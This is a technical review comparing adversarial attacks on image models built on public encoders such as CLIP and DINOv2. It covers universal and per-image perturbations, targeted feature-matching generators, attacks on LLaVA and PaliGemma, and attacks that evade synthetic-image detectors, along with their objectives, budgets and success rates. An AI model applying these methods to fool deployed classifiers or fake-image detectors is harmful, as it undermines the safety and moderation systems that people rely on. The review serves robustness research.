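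All these figures come from PubDef's designers, and many white-box defences lost most of their reported robustness when other researchers tested them. Fenaux and colleagues later found that attacks built on defended surrogates do more damage to defended victims, which supports PubDef's use of robust public models in training.

### Describing the attacker's access precisely

PubDef treats transfer and queries as separate threats, but an attacker can combine them. In *SoK*, Suya and colleagues classify 164 black-box attacks by four properties: whether the attacker can query the victim interactively, how much each answer reveals, how closely the attacker's data match the victim's training data, and whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model. They treat access to pretrained models as an additional property. They count an attacker who has a pretrained model but no data as having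 data of the same quality as the model's training data.

Under this scheme, PubDef's attacker cannot query the victim interactively and has no data, but has models trained on data like the victim's. Researchers have studied this combination more than any other and have largely neglected some situations that Suya and colleagues consider more common in practice. They have designed only one attack for services that return scores for the top few classes, and none for attackers who have plenty of data that only partly match the victim's.

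The classification also exposed an unfair comparison. ODS-RGF, which uses surrogate models to choose its queries, had been reported to beat Square Attack, but Square Attack had run without surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates in the simplest possible way. They first made adversarial examples on the surrogates, then ran Square Attack only where those examples failed to transfer.

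| Attack | Uses surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after transfer | Yes | 100% | 117 |

A company that based its query limit on the earlier comparison would have underestimated an attacker with public models by a factor of about ten. PubDef's reported tests do not include an attacker who refines a transferred example with queries. Resistance to transfer should make such an attack harder, but the separate figures for the two threats do not show how much harder.

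Suya and colleagues' results also support part of PubDef's reasoning. With a limit of 10,000 queries, attacks given the scores for all classes succeeded almost every time, while the best attack given only the winning label succeeded about 20% of the time. Hiding the scores therefore does protect a model, at least against attackers without surrogates. Transfer attacks, however, can look weaker than they are if testers stop them early. One targeted attack's success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80% when Suya and colleagues ran it longer.

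### When the victim contains a public model

The view that attackers have only substitutes assumes that the victim differs from the public models. That assumption was false for Magika, a file-type classifier that Google released as open source and also used in Gmail to send attachments to the right malware scanner. Nasr and colleagues found that the released weights were the same as those in production, so anyone who downloaded them had white-box access to the production classifier. An attack that changed ten bytes made Magika misidentify about 90% of files. The success rate dropped to 35% when the victim was a retrained version and the attacker had a single substitute. It rose again when the attacker trained more substitutes and attacked them together, which PubDef's threat model rules out. Google now uses different weights in production.

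A company that puts a head on a frozen public encoder cannot follow Google's example as easily, because retraining the whole system would require pretraining a new encoder. If it retrains only the head, an attacker still has nearly all of the system's parameters.

PubDef's threat model is a poor fit for publicly released encoders. Its surrogates are public models trained for the victim's task, which a bare encoder is not. The attacker would have to train a head to turn the encoder into a surrogate, but PubDef assumes the attacker cannot train anything. The reasons for that restriction are convincing for a whole network, but much less so for a linear head, which an ordinary computer can fit from a modest number of labelled images. An attacker who uses CLIP as a zero-shot classifier doesn't need to train anything.

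Suya and colleagues' classification similarly fails to account for shared weights, because it grades a pretrained model by how well its training data match the victim's. DINOv2 was trained on general photographs, so it would count as a poor match for attacking a crop disease classifier, even if that classifier contained DINOv2's exact weights.

PubDef's tests do not appear to cover a victim built on a public encoder. The victims were convolutional networks, a WideResNet-34-10 for the CIFAR sets and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, and Sitawarin and colleagues do not report building any of them from such an encoder. Public encoders do appear on the attacker's side, where the CIFAR-10 pool includes zero-shot CLIP and several networks that other people had fine-tuned from pretrained encoders. The nearest case is the most damaging attack on ImageNet, which used a public ResNet-50 as a surrogate, with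 the same architecture as the victim but different weights.

PubDef's 62% accuracy on ImageNet therefore cannot be assumed for a downstream model whose encoder is public. PubDef withstands unfamiliar attacks because transfer attacks resemble one another, but attacks through the victim's own encoder may not resemble those from other models. The surrogate and the victim would share the encoder's Jacobian J(x), so these attacks could be much closer to the white-box attacks that reduce PubDef's accuracy to 0%.

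A company could add the encoder, with a substitute head, to the models that PubDef trains against, but if the encoder stays frozen, only the head can adapt. If an attack gives a photograph of a diseased plant the same features as one of a healthy plant, no head can classify them differently. Fine-tuning the encoder against these attacks would let its features adapt too, and the attacker's downloaded weights would no longer exactly match the victim's.

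## The view that the encoder is known and the rest is hidden

Researchers who attack released encoders often assume an attacker who knows more than PubDef's attacker but less than a white-box one. This attacker has downloaded the victim's encoder and can compute gradients through it, but does not know the victim's task, data or head.

Ban and Dong, in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), think this assumption fits how companies build on public encoders, because an attacker can download the weights and prepare an attack before a company starts fine-tuning. A single perturbation may also fool many systems that contain the same encoder, and making it requires no queries to any of them. That weakens the objection that gradient attacks are too much trouble for real attackers, provided the attacker knows which encoder a system uses, as the attacks described below assume.

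### What papers call this attacker

Ban and Dong call the setting "quasi-black-box". *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar setting for its attack, AdvEncoder, but does not name it. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents Gen-AF, a defence from much the same group, and sorts attackers into three types by what they know about the encoder and its pretraining.

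In *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026) report results for their defence, ZePAD, in a "semi-black-box" setting. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) call their threat model "stricter" than earlier ones because the attacker has a harder goal, not because the attacker knows less.

| Paper | Encoder's weights | Pretraining images | Task, head and any fine-tuned weights | Name for the setting or attacker |
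|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban and Dong, 2022 | Yes | Yes | No | Quasi-black-box |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2023 (AdvEncoder) | Yes | No | No | None |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2024 (Gen-AF) | Yes | Yes | No | Full upstream-knowledge |
| Same paper | Yes | No | No | Partial upstream-knowledge |
| Same paper | No | No | No | Transfer-based black-box |
| Pulfer and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | Not needed | No | White-box |
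| Lei and colleagues, 2026 (ZePAD) | Yes | Not needed | No | Semi-black-box |
| Lei and colleagues, 2026 (targeted attack) | Yes | Not needed | No | None |

All these attackers except the transfer-based one are grey-box by the definition given earlier. The names differ because some describe what the attacker knows about the encoder, and others what the attacker knows about the whole victim. Ban and Dong call the setting nearly black-box because the attacker lacks the victim's fine-tuned weights. Pulfer and colleagues base their terms on the encoder, calling an attack "white-box" if the attacker holds the encoder inside the victim and "black-box" if the attacker has to use a different one. The Gen-AF paper also uses "quasi-white-box" for a victim with a frozen encoder, because the attacker then has most of the network.

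These names can mislead a company that wants to know whether secrecy helps. One "white-box" attack by Pulfer and colleagues reduced a classifier's accuracy to 0.1% without using the classifier's head. Hiding the head would therefore not have stopped the attack, though the name "white-box" might suggest otherwise.

The Gen-AF and ZePAD papers describe Ban and Dong's attack as working without the pretraining images. However, Ban and Dong computed their perturbations on ImageNet, which the encoders' developers had also used for pretraining.

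### One perturbation for every image

Ban and Dong wanted a universal perturbation, a single pattern δ that the attacker adds to every image, and they wanted it to work even after a company fine-tunes the encoder. When they compared encoders before and after fine-tuning, they found that the first layers had changed least. These layers detect edges and textures, which photographs of all kinds share. Ban and Dong therefore ignored the encoder's final features and looked for the pattern that makes the first layer respond as strongly as possible:

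maximise the average of ‖f₁(x + δ)‖² over images x, with no entry of δ larger than 0.05.

Here f₁(x) is the output of the first layer, and pixel values run from 0 to 1. The gradient passes through only this layer, so the attacker doesn't use the rest of the encoder. In a fine-tuned car classifier, the unusually strong signals masked the features that mattered, such as tyres and lamps.

A perturbation made using only ImageNet may not suit datasets with different brightness and contrast. The best version of the attack therefore also maximises the first layer's response to images of random noise, with brightness and contrast resampled each time.

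Ban and Dong fine-tuned three encoders on ten datasets, including ones of cars, pets, food, birds and house numbers. The table gives the average error rate under attack.

| Encoder | Best earlier universal attack | Ban and Dong's best attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 59.3% | 72.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 69.3% | 77.8% |
| Vision transformer | 77.7% | 95.3% |

They call these figures attack success rates, but they count every error on the test set, including images that the victim would have got wrong anyway. They also saved each perturbation at four stages of its computation and reported the best result. An attacker who could not test against the victim would have to guess which stage to use. Error rates also varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. On ResNet-101, the error rate was above 76% on eight datasets but only 14.6% on CIFAR-10 and 11.4% on house numbers.

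Knowledge of the wrong task can mislead an attacker. The best earlier attack on ResNet-101, for example, used an ImageNet classification head. It caused errors on 94.6% of ImageNet images, compared with 37.4% for the simplest version of Ban and Dong's attack. On the ten other datasets, however, the earlier attack averaged 59% and Ban and Dong's averaged 67%.

Ban and Dong attribute this to how similar the gradients for different images are. In their attack, gradients for successive images had an average cosine similarity of 0.61, so a direction that works on one image tends to work on others, even from another dataset. For the earlier attack, the average was 0.0008, or almost no similarity.

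AdvEncoder is for an attacker who does not have the pretraining images and uses other photographs instead. Zhou and colleagues point out that pushing an image's features far from their clean value may not change the prediction, because the image may end up in another part of the same class. Without labels, the attacker cannot tell whether this has happened. Zhou and colleagues reasoned that because networks rely heavily on texture, changing fine texture is more likely to push the image out of its class.

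They train a small network, called a generator, that turns a fixed list of random numbers into a perturbation. Its training minimises

L = L_adv + 5 · L_hfc + L_q.

L_adv falls as the attacked image's features become less similar to those of its clean version and more similar to those of other images. L_hfc falls as the fine texture changes more, and L_q penalises large changes to the image. The same generator can produce a patch, which covers a small area instead of changing the whole image slightly. A patch is visible, but an attacker could print one and put it in front of a camera.

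Zhou and colleagues attacked small encoders that other researchers had pretrained by fourteen methods on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. They used a perturbation that could change each pixel value by up to 10/255, and a patch that covered 3% of the image, or about 11 by 11 pixels at the size they used. Averaged across all their combinations of data, the perturbation succeeded 79% of the time against the CIFAR-10 encoders and 74% against the ImageNet encoders, while the patch succeeded 88% and 93% of the time, respectively. In an image search over traffic signs, the patch cut the retrieval score from 84–94% to 10–14%.

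Those averages include easy cases in which the attacker's images come from the victim's own dataset. In a harder case, the encoder was pretrained on ImageNet, the attacker had only CIFAR-10 images, and the victim classified something else. The perturbation then succeeded on average 57% of the time on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and 72% of the time on traffic signs. When the attacker used ImageNet pictures instead, the rates rose to 64% and 78%. Access to the pretraining images, which separates Gen-AF's "full" attacker from its "partial" one, raised the success rate by about seven percentage points. Some of that gain may come from ImageNet's greater variety rather than its use in pretraining.

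Zhou and colleagues also compared the two universal attacks directly. On six ImageNet encoders, with CIFAR-10 images for the attacker and STL-10 for the victim, AdvEncoder's perturbation averaged 56% and the best version of Ban and Dong's averaged 42%. However, Zhou and colleagues kept the victim's encoder frozen by default. Ban and Dong chose the first layer because fine-tuning changes it least, a choice that brings no benefit when the encoder is frozen.

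### A separate perturbation for each image

An attacker who can compute gradients for every image does not have to settle for one pattern that suits them all. Pulfer and colleagues run PGD separately on each image and minimise the cosine similarity between the attacked and the clean features:

minimise cos(f(x′) − μ, f(x) − μ), with x′ inside the budget.

The vector μ is the average of the features over a sample of images. Subtracting it matters because some encoders give all images nearly the same large feature values. For example, two images with the features (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, even though the only feature that varies between them has opposite signs. Subtracting the average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine similarity is −1. After centring, the attack therefore pushes an image's features towards the opposite side of the average.

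Pulfer and colleagues ran the attacks for 50 steps and compared them at the same image quality, which corresponds to a typical pixel change of 1% of the brightness range. They trained one head for classification and one for segmentation on a frozen small DINOv2 model, using Pascal VOC, a standard set of everyday photographs. DINOv2 is a vision transformer, so it cuts an image into small patches. It produces one feature vector for each patch and one for the whole image, called the class token. An attacker who does not know the head does not know which of these vectors it uses.

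| Attack | Head the attacker needs | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.3% | 81.4% |
| On the class token | None | 7.9% | 19.2% |
| On the patch vectors | None | 0.1% | 11.6% |
| On the classifier | Classification | 0.0% | 19.8% |
| On the segmenter | Segmentation | 40.6% | 9.2% |

The segmentation score measures how well the predicted regions overlap with the true ones. Attacking the patch vectors damaged each task almost as much as the attack designed for it, whereas the attack on the segmenter left the classifier with more than 40% accuracy. But the scores near zero also show that the budget was generous. If both attacks succeed on nearly every image, the test cannot measure how much knowing the head would have helped an attacker with a smaller budget.

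The attack also worked on models with very different outputs. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet-style photographs fell from 56% to 0.03%. For PaliGemma, Pulfer and colleagues attacked only the features from SigLIP and never ran the language model. A score that compares PaliGemma's captions with human ones fell from 131.4 to 16.4. A picture of dogs sniffing the ground near a fire hydrant was captioned "A cat is eating a dead mouse on a table." Accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell less, from 95.9% to 76.0%, although guessing would already score about 50%.

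Larger encoders were slightly more robust. In a search for photographs of Oxford buildings, the attack lowered the score on easy queries from 82.1% to 0.6% with the smallest DINOv2 model and from 85.2% to 7.4% with the largest.

Pulfer and colleagues then tested what happens if the attacker has the wrong encoder. They made adversarial examples on each of a range of encoders and tried them on victims built on the others. The examples transferred only sometimes, most noticeably between models pretrained with DINO (a predecessor of DINOv2) and those pretrained with MSN. Transfer was more likely between two sizes of the same kind of model, but even then it often failed, and the researchers found no clear pattern. Knowing the exact encoder therefore matters a great deal for this attack, which is a reason to treat this attacker separately from one who has only public substitutes.

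### Choosing the wrong answer without knowing the labels

The attacks so far are untargeted. A targeted attack is harder in any setting, because the image has to be classified as one particular class instead of any wrong one. It is harder still for an attacker who knows only the encoder, because the hidden head determines the boundaries between classes. The attacker may not even know what the classes are.

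Lei and colleagues avoid this problem by using an image as the target. The attacker chooses any photograph, called the threat image, and changes other images until the encoder gives them nearly the same features as the threat image. The head should then produce the same output for the changed images as for the threat image. Pulfer and colleagues had already described targeted attacks that move an image's features to a chosen point, but they tested only untargeted attacks.

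A linear head shows how close the features have to be. Suppose the head gives class c the score w_c · z + b_c for features z, where w_c is a list of weights and b_c a constant, and that the threat image wins class t by a margin m over class j. If an attacked image's features lie within a distance η of the threat image's, the margin can shrink by at most

‖w_t − w_j‖ · η.

If the margin is 3, the distance between the two lists of weights is 2 and η is 1, the attacked image's margin over class j is still at least 1. The attacker does not know the weights or the margin, but can make η as small as the budget allows.

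Lei and colleagues again train a generator, but this one takes an image x as input and produces a perturbation G(x) made for it. Its training minimises

2 · ‖f(x + G(x)) − f(x_t)‖ + ‖G(x)‖,

where x_t is the threat image. The first term brings the features together, and the second keeps the change small.

The attack needed a separate perturbation for each image to succeed reliably. With a single shared perturbation, the average success rate over seven encoders was 35% on CIFAR-10, 76% on STL-10 and 9% on the animal photographs in Animals-10. With the generator, which makes a perturbation for each image, it was above 99.9% on all three. In a targeted attack, a shared perturbation has to move very different images to the same point, whereas in an untargeted attack they can end up at different points.

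The attack counts as successful when the victim gives the attacked image the same label as it gives the threat image. This gives the attacker less control than the word "targeted" suggests. Nine of the threat images came from Animals-10 and included an elephant and a spider, which are not among the classes of CIFAR-10 or STL-10. The victim still assigns the elephant one of its own labels, and the attack makes it assign the same label to other images, but the attacker does not choose that label. To make a crop classifier output "healthy", an attacker would have to know that it classifies crops and use a photograph of a healthy plant as the threat image.

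The main experiments covered ten encoders, each pretrained on CIFAR-10 with a different method, and victims trained on three datasets. The table gives the average success rate over the ten encoders.

| Attacker's images | CIFAR-10 victim | STL-10 victim | Animals-10 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 93.4% | 60.8% |
| STL-10 | 99.3% | 94.8% | 88.6% |
| Animals-10 | 99.4% | 95.4% | 97.7% |

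The pretraining method made the most difference in the hardest combination, where the attacker had only CIFAR-10 and the victim classified animals. Success ranged from 21.2% for an encoder pretrained with MoCo v3 to 98.3% for one pretrained with SupCon, which uses labels. Each dataset has ten classes, so an attack that did nothing would still score about 10%, the share of images already in the target class, and 21.2% is not far above that.

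The measure of distance also mattered. Cosine similarity, which Pulfer and colleagues used successfully for their untargeted attack, gave success rates from 0% to 100% depending on the encoder. Lei and colleagues suspect this is because cosine similarity ignores the length of the feature vector. That may not be the whole explanation, because the length affects a linear head's choice of class only through the constants b_c.

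A generator trained on one encoder often worked on others. When Lei and colleagues trained it on an encoder from one of four pretraining methods, it averaged between 56% and 81% on encoders from the other methods. That is much better transfer than Pulfer and colleagues found, but Lei and colleagues' encoders all had the same architecture and pretraining data. Even so, one combination reached only 3.6%.

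Lei and colleagues clip these perturbations to a budget ε but do not report its value, so it is hard to judge how visible the perturbations are. When they raised the weight on matching the features from 2 to 5, the changes became noticeable, and when they removed the penalty on large changes, the images looked different from the originals. The budget alone was evidently too loose to keep the changes invisible. Their success rates therefore cannot be compared directly with those of attacks limited to 8/255 or 10/255.

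### Small test sets and frozen encoders

One objection to this research is that its victim models are too easy to attack. Researchers often put a new head on a small frozen encoder and test it on a few simple classes, while a company might use a larger encoder, fine-tune it and handle messier images. The objection applies more to some of the four attacks than to others.

| Attack | Main victims | Test data | Encoder in the main tests | Largest pixel change |
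|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban and Dong | ResNet-50, ResNet-101, vision transformer | Ten datasets, 224 by 224 pixels | Fine-tuned | 0.05, about 13/255 |
| Zhou and colleagues (AdvEncoder) | ResNet-18 | Four datasets, 64 by 64 pixels | Frozen | 10/255, or a patch |
| Pulfer and colleagues | Vision transformers with 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters | Several, from ten classes to open questions | Frozen | 8/255 |
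| Lei and colleagues (targeted attack) | ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-10 | Three datasets of ten classes | Frozen | Not given |

It applies most strongly to the targeted attack. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 small training images, so an encoder pretrained on it has little in common with CLIP or DINOv2. Each of its ten classes also tends to take up a large part of the feature space, which makes a particular class easier to hit. Lei and colleagues also tested CLIP, with success rates from 68% to 100%, but on the same three datasets. They have not shown that the attack can hit a chosen class among hundreds.

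AdvEncoder's victim models were inaccurate even without an attack. Those built on ImageNet encoders classified only 61% to 66% of clean STL-10 images correctly, probably in part because the encoder and images were small. Zhou and colleagues define the attacker's goal as changing the model's prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct. They also tested the attack on CLIP and on a larger encoder fine-tuned for object detection, and report that it worked there too.

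Pulfer and colleagues mostly froze the encoder, and their transfer tests used Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. But CLIP and PaliGemma are large models that other organisations built and released, and neither is limited to a few simple classes. The results on these models are the best evidence that the attack's success is not just a product of small test sets.

The objection mostly doesn't apply to Ban and Dong, who fine-tuned every victim and used varied datasets at full size. However, their paper allowed the largest pixel changes of the three that state a limit, and their results differed widely between datasets.

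An untargeted attack may be harder when the victim model has fewer classes, if those classes are very different from each other. A slight shift in the features may be enough to change the prediction of a model that classifies 200 bird species, whereas changing a ten-class model's prediction from ship to frog takes a larger shift.

Freezing the encoder favours the attacker. Three of the four papers relied mainly on frozen encoders but also tested fine-tuned ones. Zhou et al. and Lei et al. report that their attacks still worked well after full fine-tuning, but Pulfer et al. found that theirs lost most of its effect.

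## Whether knowing the encoder is as good as knowing the whole model

The feature-shift attacks described above push an image's features far from their clean values without using the head. They can fail if moving the features in that direction doesn't change the head's output.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose an encoder takes two numbers and stretches the second:

f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, 5x₂).

The head outputs "yes" if the first feature is positive and "no" if it is negative. The input is (0.4, 0), and the attacker may change it by up to 0.5 under the L2 norm.

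| Change to the input | Features | Distance the features move | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.4, 0) | 0 | Yes |
| (0, 0.5) | (0.4, 2.5) | 2.5 | Yes |
| (−0.5, 0) | (−0.1, 0) | 0.5 | No |

An attacker who wants the largest feature shift uses the whole budget on x₂, because the encoder multiplies any change there by five. This moves the features by 2.5 but doesn't change the answer, and a larger budget would not help because the attacker would put all of it into x₂ again. An attacker who has the head changes x₁ instead, which moves the features only a fifth as far but flips the answer. This attack needs a budget only slightly above 0.4.

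The first-order rule for transfer gives the same result. The gradient of the victim's loss lies along x₁ and the first attacker's step lies along x₂, so the cosine between them is zero.

The attacker can do better, even without the head's weights, by using a few labelled examples. Suppose the attacker has four, with features (1, 3) and (1, −3) for "yes" and (−1, 3) and (−1, −3) for "no". The class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which differ only in the first feature, x₁, so the attacker knows to change x₁. Hiding the head therefore protects a model only to the extent that the attacker cannot guess which directions in feature space matter.

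Many attacks on encoders lower the cosine similarity between clean and attacked features instead of increasing the distance. This works in the example, where changing x₁ by −0.5 reverses the features' direction and gives a cosine similarity of −1. But if the input is (0.4, 0.35), the features are (0.4, 1.75), and the second feature mostly determines their direction. The lowest similarity within the budget is then about −0.84, at a point where the first feature is still about 0.16, so the answer remains "yes", although changing x₁ alone would still flip it.

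### When a feature shift must reach the next layer

For some systems, one can prove that a feature shift will at least reach the next part of the model. LLaVA, which answers questions about images, passes CLIP's features through a connecting layer into a language model. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, show that if this layer is linear with weight matrix W, then

‖change in the layer's output‖ ≥ σ · ‖change in the features‖,

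where σ is the smallest singular value of W, the least factor by which the layer stretches any direction. With σ = 0.2, a feature shift of 10 changes the language model's input by at least 2.

The guarantee is useful only if σ is above zero, and for most classification heads it is not. A linear head for ten classes on the small DINOv2 model turns 384 features into ten scores, so the features can shift in at least 374 independent directions without changing any score. Even for LLaVA, the inequality shows only that the language model's input changes, and the answer may stay the same.

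Mei and colleagues therefore also tested the attack. VEAttack lowers the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked features of CLIP's image patches, without using the language model or the question. The table compares it with white-box attacks on a version of LLaVA with about seven billion parameters. APGD is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and the ensemble combines several white-box attacks.

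| Attack | Parts of the model it uses | Caption score | Accuracy on questions about text in images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 115.5 | 37.1% |
| APGD | All | 13.1 | 8.1% |
| Ensemble | All | 3.1 | 0.0% |
| VEAttack, budget 4/255 | Encoder | 7.1 | 10.1% |

VEAttack did more damage to captions than APGD. A white-box attacker could have run VEAttack too, so APGD's result understates what such an attacker can do. The ensemble beat VEAttack on both tasks, most clearly on question answering, where it left no correct answers. But it took nearly five times as long on the captioning data (41.9 hours against 8.5), and a white-box attack has to be rerun for each task.

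VEAttack's success depended on two good guesses about how LLaVA uses the encoder. LLaVA takes its visual information from the patch features. When Mei and colleagues attacked CLIP's class token instead, with a budget of 2/255, the caption score fell only to 43.6, compared with 10.8 for the patch features. The choice of distance measure mattered about as much, since an attack that increased the Euclidean distance between clean and attacked patch features left a score of 46.9. Mei and colleagues suggest that this attack may concentrate the change in a few features that barely affect the connecting layer, much as the first attacker in the example puts the whole change into x₂.

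### What the other information is worth

Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, tried to measure how much an attacker who has the encoder gains from knowing other things about the victim. They took 21 released encoders and trained 352 image classifiers on top of them. The classifiers for each encoder differed in three ways:

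- the dataset, which was CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a set of pet photographs or a set of flower photographs;
- the tuning mode, meaning whether training changed only the head or all the weights;
- the depth of the head, which had one layer or three.

Each classifier was the victim in turn, with the other classifiers built on the same encoder as surrogates. This gave about 20,000 comparisons between surrogates and victims, counting different attacks separately. If a surrogate differs from the victim only in its dataset, for example, the gap between the transferred attack and a white-box attack shows how much weaker the attack is when the attacker uses the wrong dataset.

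Using the wrong tuning mode weakened the attack most, followed by using the wrong dataset. The depth of the head mattered least. The ranking was similar for targeted and untargeted attacks. Surrogates worked well against victim models with a frozen encoder, but much less well when the company had retrained all the weights. In that case, the other information made little difference.

However, an attacker who doesn't know the dataset may still guess it correctly, or train surrogates on several datasets and attack them together. The comparisons used one surrogate at a time, so they may overstate the value of keeping the dataset secret.

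Arakelyan and colleagues also designed a "backbone attack" that needs no head at all. It uses PGD to

maximise 1 − cos(f(x′), f(x)), with x′ inside the budget.

In this attack, PGD has to start from a random point because the cosine similarity is at its maximum at the clean image, so its gradient there is zero. The attack resembles the one by Pulfer and colleagues, except that it does not subtract the average features first.

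The backbone attack transferred better than almost all the surrogates and came close to white-box PGD, even though the surrogates contained the same encoder plus a trained head. An attacker who uses no head at least avoids the error introduced by a head trained for the wrong task, which can point an attack in directions that don't matter to the victim, as the ImageNet head did in Ban and Dong's experiments.

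On average, the backbone attack also changed the victim's output probabilities more than white-box PGD did. Arakelyan and colleagues take this as a sign of a more disruptive attack. One would also expect this from an attack designed to cause a large shift rather than to reach the nearest decision boundary, and a large change in the probabilities does not always change the answer.

### Testing the claim that the weights are worth everything else

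Arakelyan and colleagues claim that having the encoder's weights is worth as much to an attacker as having all the other information about the victim. They trained two sets of classifiers with the same datasets, tuning modes and head depths, but used different batch sizes so that the final weights differed. One set served as victims and the other as surrogates. Attacking each victim from its matching surrogate simulated an attacker who knows everything except the victim's final weights. They compared this with the backbone attack, which uses only the encoder, and found that the backbone attack did at least as well on average.

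The comparison has two weaknesses. It covers only one encoder, a ResNet-50 pretrained with SwAV, and the surrogates that supposedly lack the victim's weights all start from that encoder. If training changes only the head, the surrogate contains an exact copy of the victim's encoder. A ResNet-50 encoder has about 23.5 million parameters and a one-layer head for ten classes has 20,490, so this surrogate shares more than 99.9% of its parameters with the victim.

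Both attackers in the test therefore had at least the original encoder. The result suggests that an attacker who has the encoder gains little from also knowing the dataset, tuning mode and head depth, at least for this encoder and these tasks. It does not show how much the encoder itself helps an attacker. Testing that would require surrogates that start from a different encoder but match the victim in every other respect.

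The comparison with black-box attacks is also weak. Arakelyan and colleagues report that the backbone attack easily beat what they describe as a strong attack with "a sizeable query and iteration budget". That attack was *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), which repeatedly changes small squares at random positions in the image and was designed to need few queries. On ImageNet, its untargeted version needed between a third and a half as many queries as the best earlier attack in several comparisons. Arakelyan and colleagues allowed it 10 queries per image, although it had needed more than 2,000 on average in Suya and colleagues' tests. A limit of 10 may be realistic for a closely guarded service, but the comparison shows little about how access to the encoder's weights compares with ordinary query access.

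Like Ban and Dong's, the success rates include images that the victim would have misclassified without an attack. For the five encoders pretrained to colour black-and-white pictures, the average rate was 88% to 90% on CIFAR-10 and 98% to 99% on CIFAR-100. Random guessing would be wrong on 90% of CIFAR-10 images and 99% of CIFAR-100 images, so these rates could come from very successful attacks or from classifiers that were poor to begin with. For the other encoders, the average on CIFAR-10 was between 48% and 63%.

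The encoders are also mostly older ones. They include several versions of AlexNet and many of ResNet-50, but not CLIP, SigLIP or DINOv2.

### Detectors of synthetic images

In *Backbone is All You Need*, Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026) tested the backbone attack on a different kind of victim, synthetic-image detectors, which estimate whether a picture is a photograph or the output of an image generator. Many recent detectors combine a large frozen encoder with a small trained head.

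Musso and colleagues built detectors on the encoders CLIP, DINOv2 and Swin, another vision transformer. Each detector had a two-layer head. They tested the detectors on 1,000 real photographs and 9,000 images from nine generators, and the attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Unlike Arakelyan and colleagues, they counted success only on images the detector had classified correctly before the attack.

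Musso and colleagues' own attack, SIAA, assumes that the attacker has the encoder and some labelled examples of real and generated images, but not the detector's head. The attacker trains a stand-in head to separate the two kinds of image, and uses CLIP's text encoder to represent the two possible answers as sentences. The attack then follows the gradient through the stand-in head and the true encoder. For comparison, they also tried a simpler version with a single trained linear layer and no text.

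| What the attacker uses besides the encoder | CLIP | Swin | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (feature shift alone) | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| One trained linear layer | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| SIAA's stand-in head | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| The detector's own head (white-box PGD) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

Feature shift alone was only about half as successful as the white-box attack, while the attack using a stand-in head was almost as successful. The title *Backbone is All You Need* is misleading, because the attacker also needed to know the task and have examples of it. Both are easy to get for a detector of generated images, since its task is common knowledge and anyone can collect real and generated images.

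Musso and colleagues also report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen generated image a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Feature shift alone lowered the AUC from 0.88 to 0.54 for CLIP, from 0.79 to 0.47 for Swin, and from 0.83 to 0.63 for DINOv2. By this measure, the CLIP and Swin detectors could no longer tell generated images from real ones when the attacker had changed every image, even though about half of their individual answers had survived. The stand-in head reduced the AUC of both detectors to 0.00, meaning that they consistently rated generated images as more real than photographs.

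Even the white-box attack on DINOv2 failed on more than a third of images. Musso and colleagues attribute this to DINOv2's training, which they think makes its feature space more stable and leaves fewer sharp gradients for an attacker to exploit. But Pulfer and colleagues' white-box attack reduced a small DINOv2 classifier's accuracy to zero. Pulfer and colleagues ran PGD for 50 steps, while Musso and colleagues set a limit of 14 to match Arakelyan and colleagues. The tasks and model sizes may also have made a difference. Still, a white-box attacker could probably do better than 0.62, so the small gap between 0.56 and 0.62 does not prove that the stand-in head is nearly as good as the real one.

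### Other heads, other data and the wrong encoder

In the main tests, the attacker trained the stand-in head on the same data as the detector, with the same data augmentation (random crops, blurs and colour changes that make training more varied). Musso and colleagues relaxed this generous assumption for the CLIP detector, against which SIAA had worked best.

| Difference from the main test | Success rate |
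|---|---|
| None | 1.000 |
| Detector's head has one layer | 0.981 |
| Detector's head has three layers | 0.990 |
| Attacker has 200 labelled images instead of 20,000 | 0.985 |
| Attacker does not know the augmentation | 0.985 |
| 200 images and unknown augmentation | 0.960 |
| Different training images | 0.850 |
| Different training images and unknown augmentation | 0.700 |

The depth of the head hardly mattered, which agrees with Arakelyan and colleagues' ranking, and neither did the number of labelled images. Success fell more when the attacker's examples came from a different source, with generated images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and real ones from a different collection of photographs. Even when the augmentation was also unknown, success was 0.70, compared with 0.50 for feature shift alone. So an imperfect stand-in head was better than none, although Musso and colleagues tried only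 one alternative dataset.

In the next test, the attacker used a different encoder from the detector's. Adversarial images made on CLIP succeeded against the Swin detector about 56% of the time, and those made on Swin succeeded about as often against CLIP. Images made on DINOv2 succeeded 31% of the time against CLIP and 28% against Swin. Images made on CLIP or Swin fooled the DINOv2 detector only 8% to 10% of the time.

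These results allow a comparison between an attacker who has the encoder but knows nothing about the task and one who knows the task but has the wrong encoder. Arakelyan and colleagues did not make this comparison in their test.

| Detector's encoder | Right encoder, no task data | Wrong encoder, task data | Right encoder and task data |
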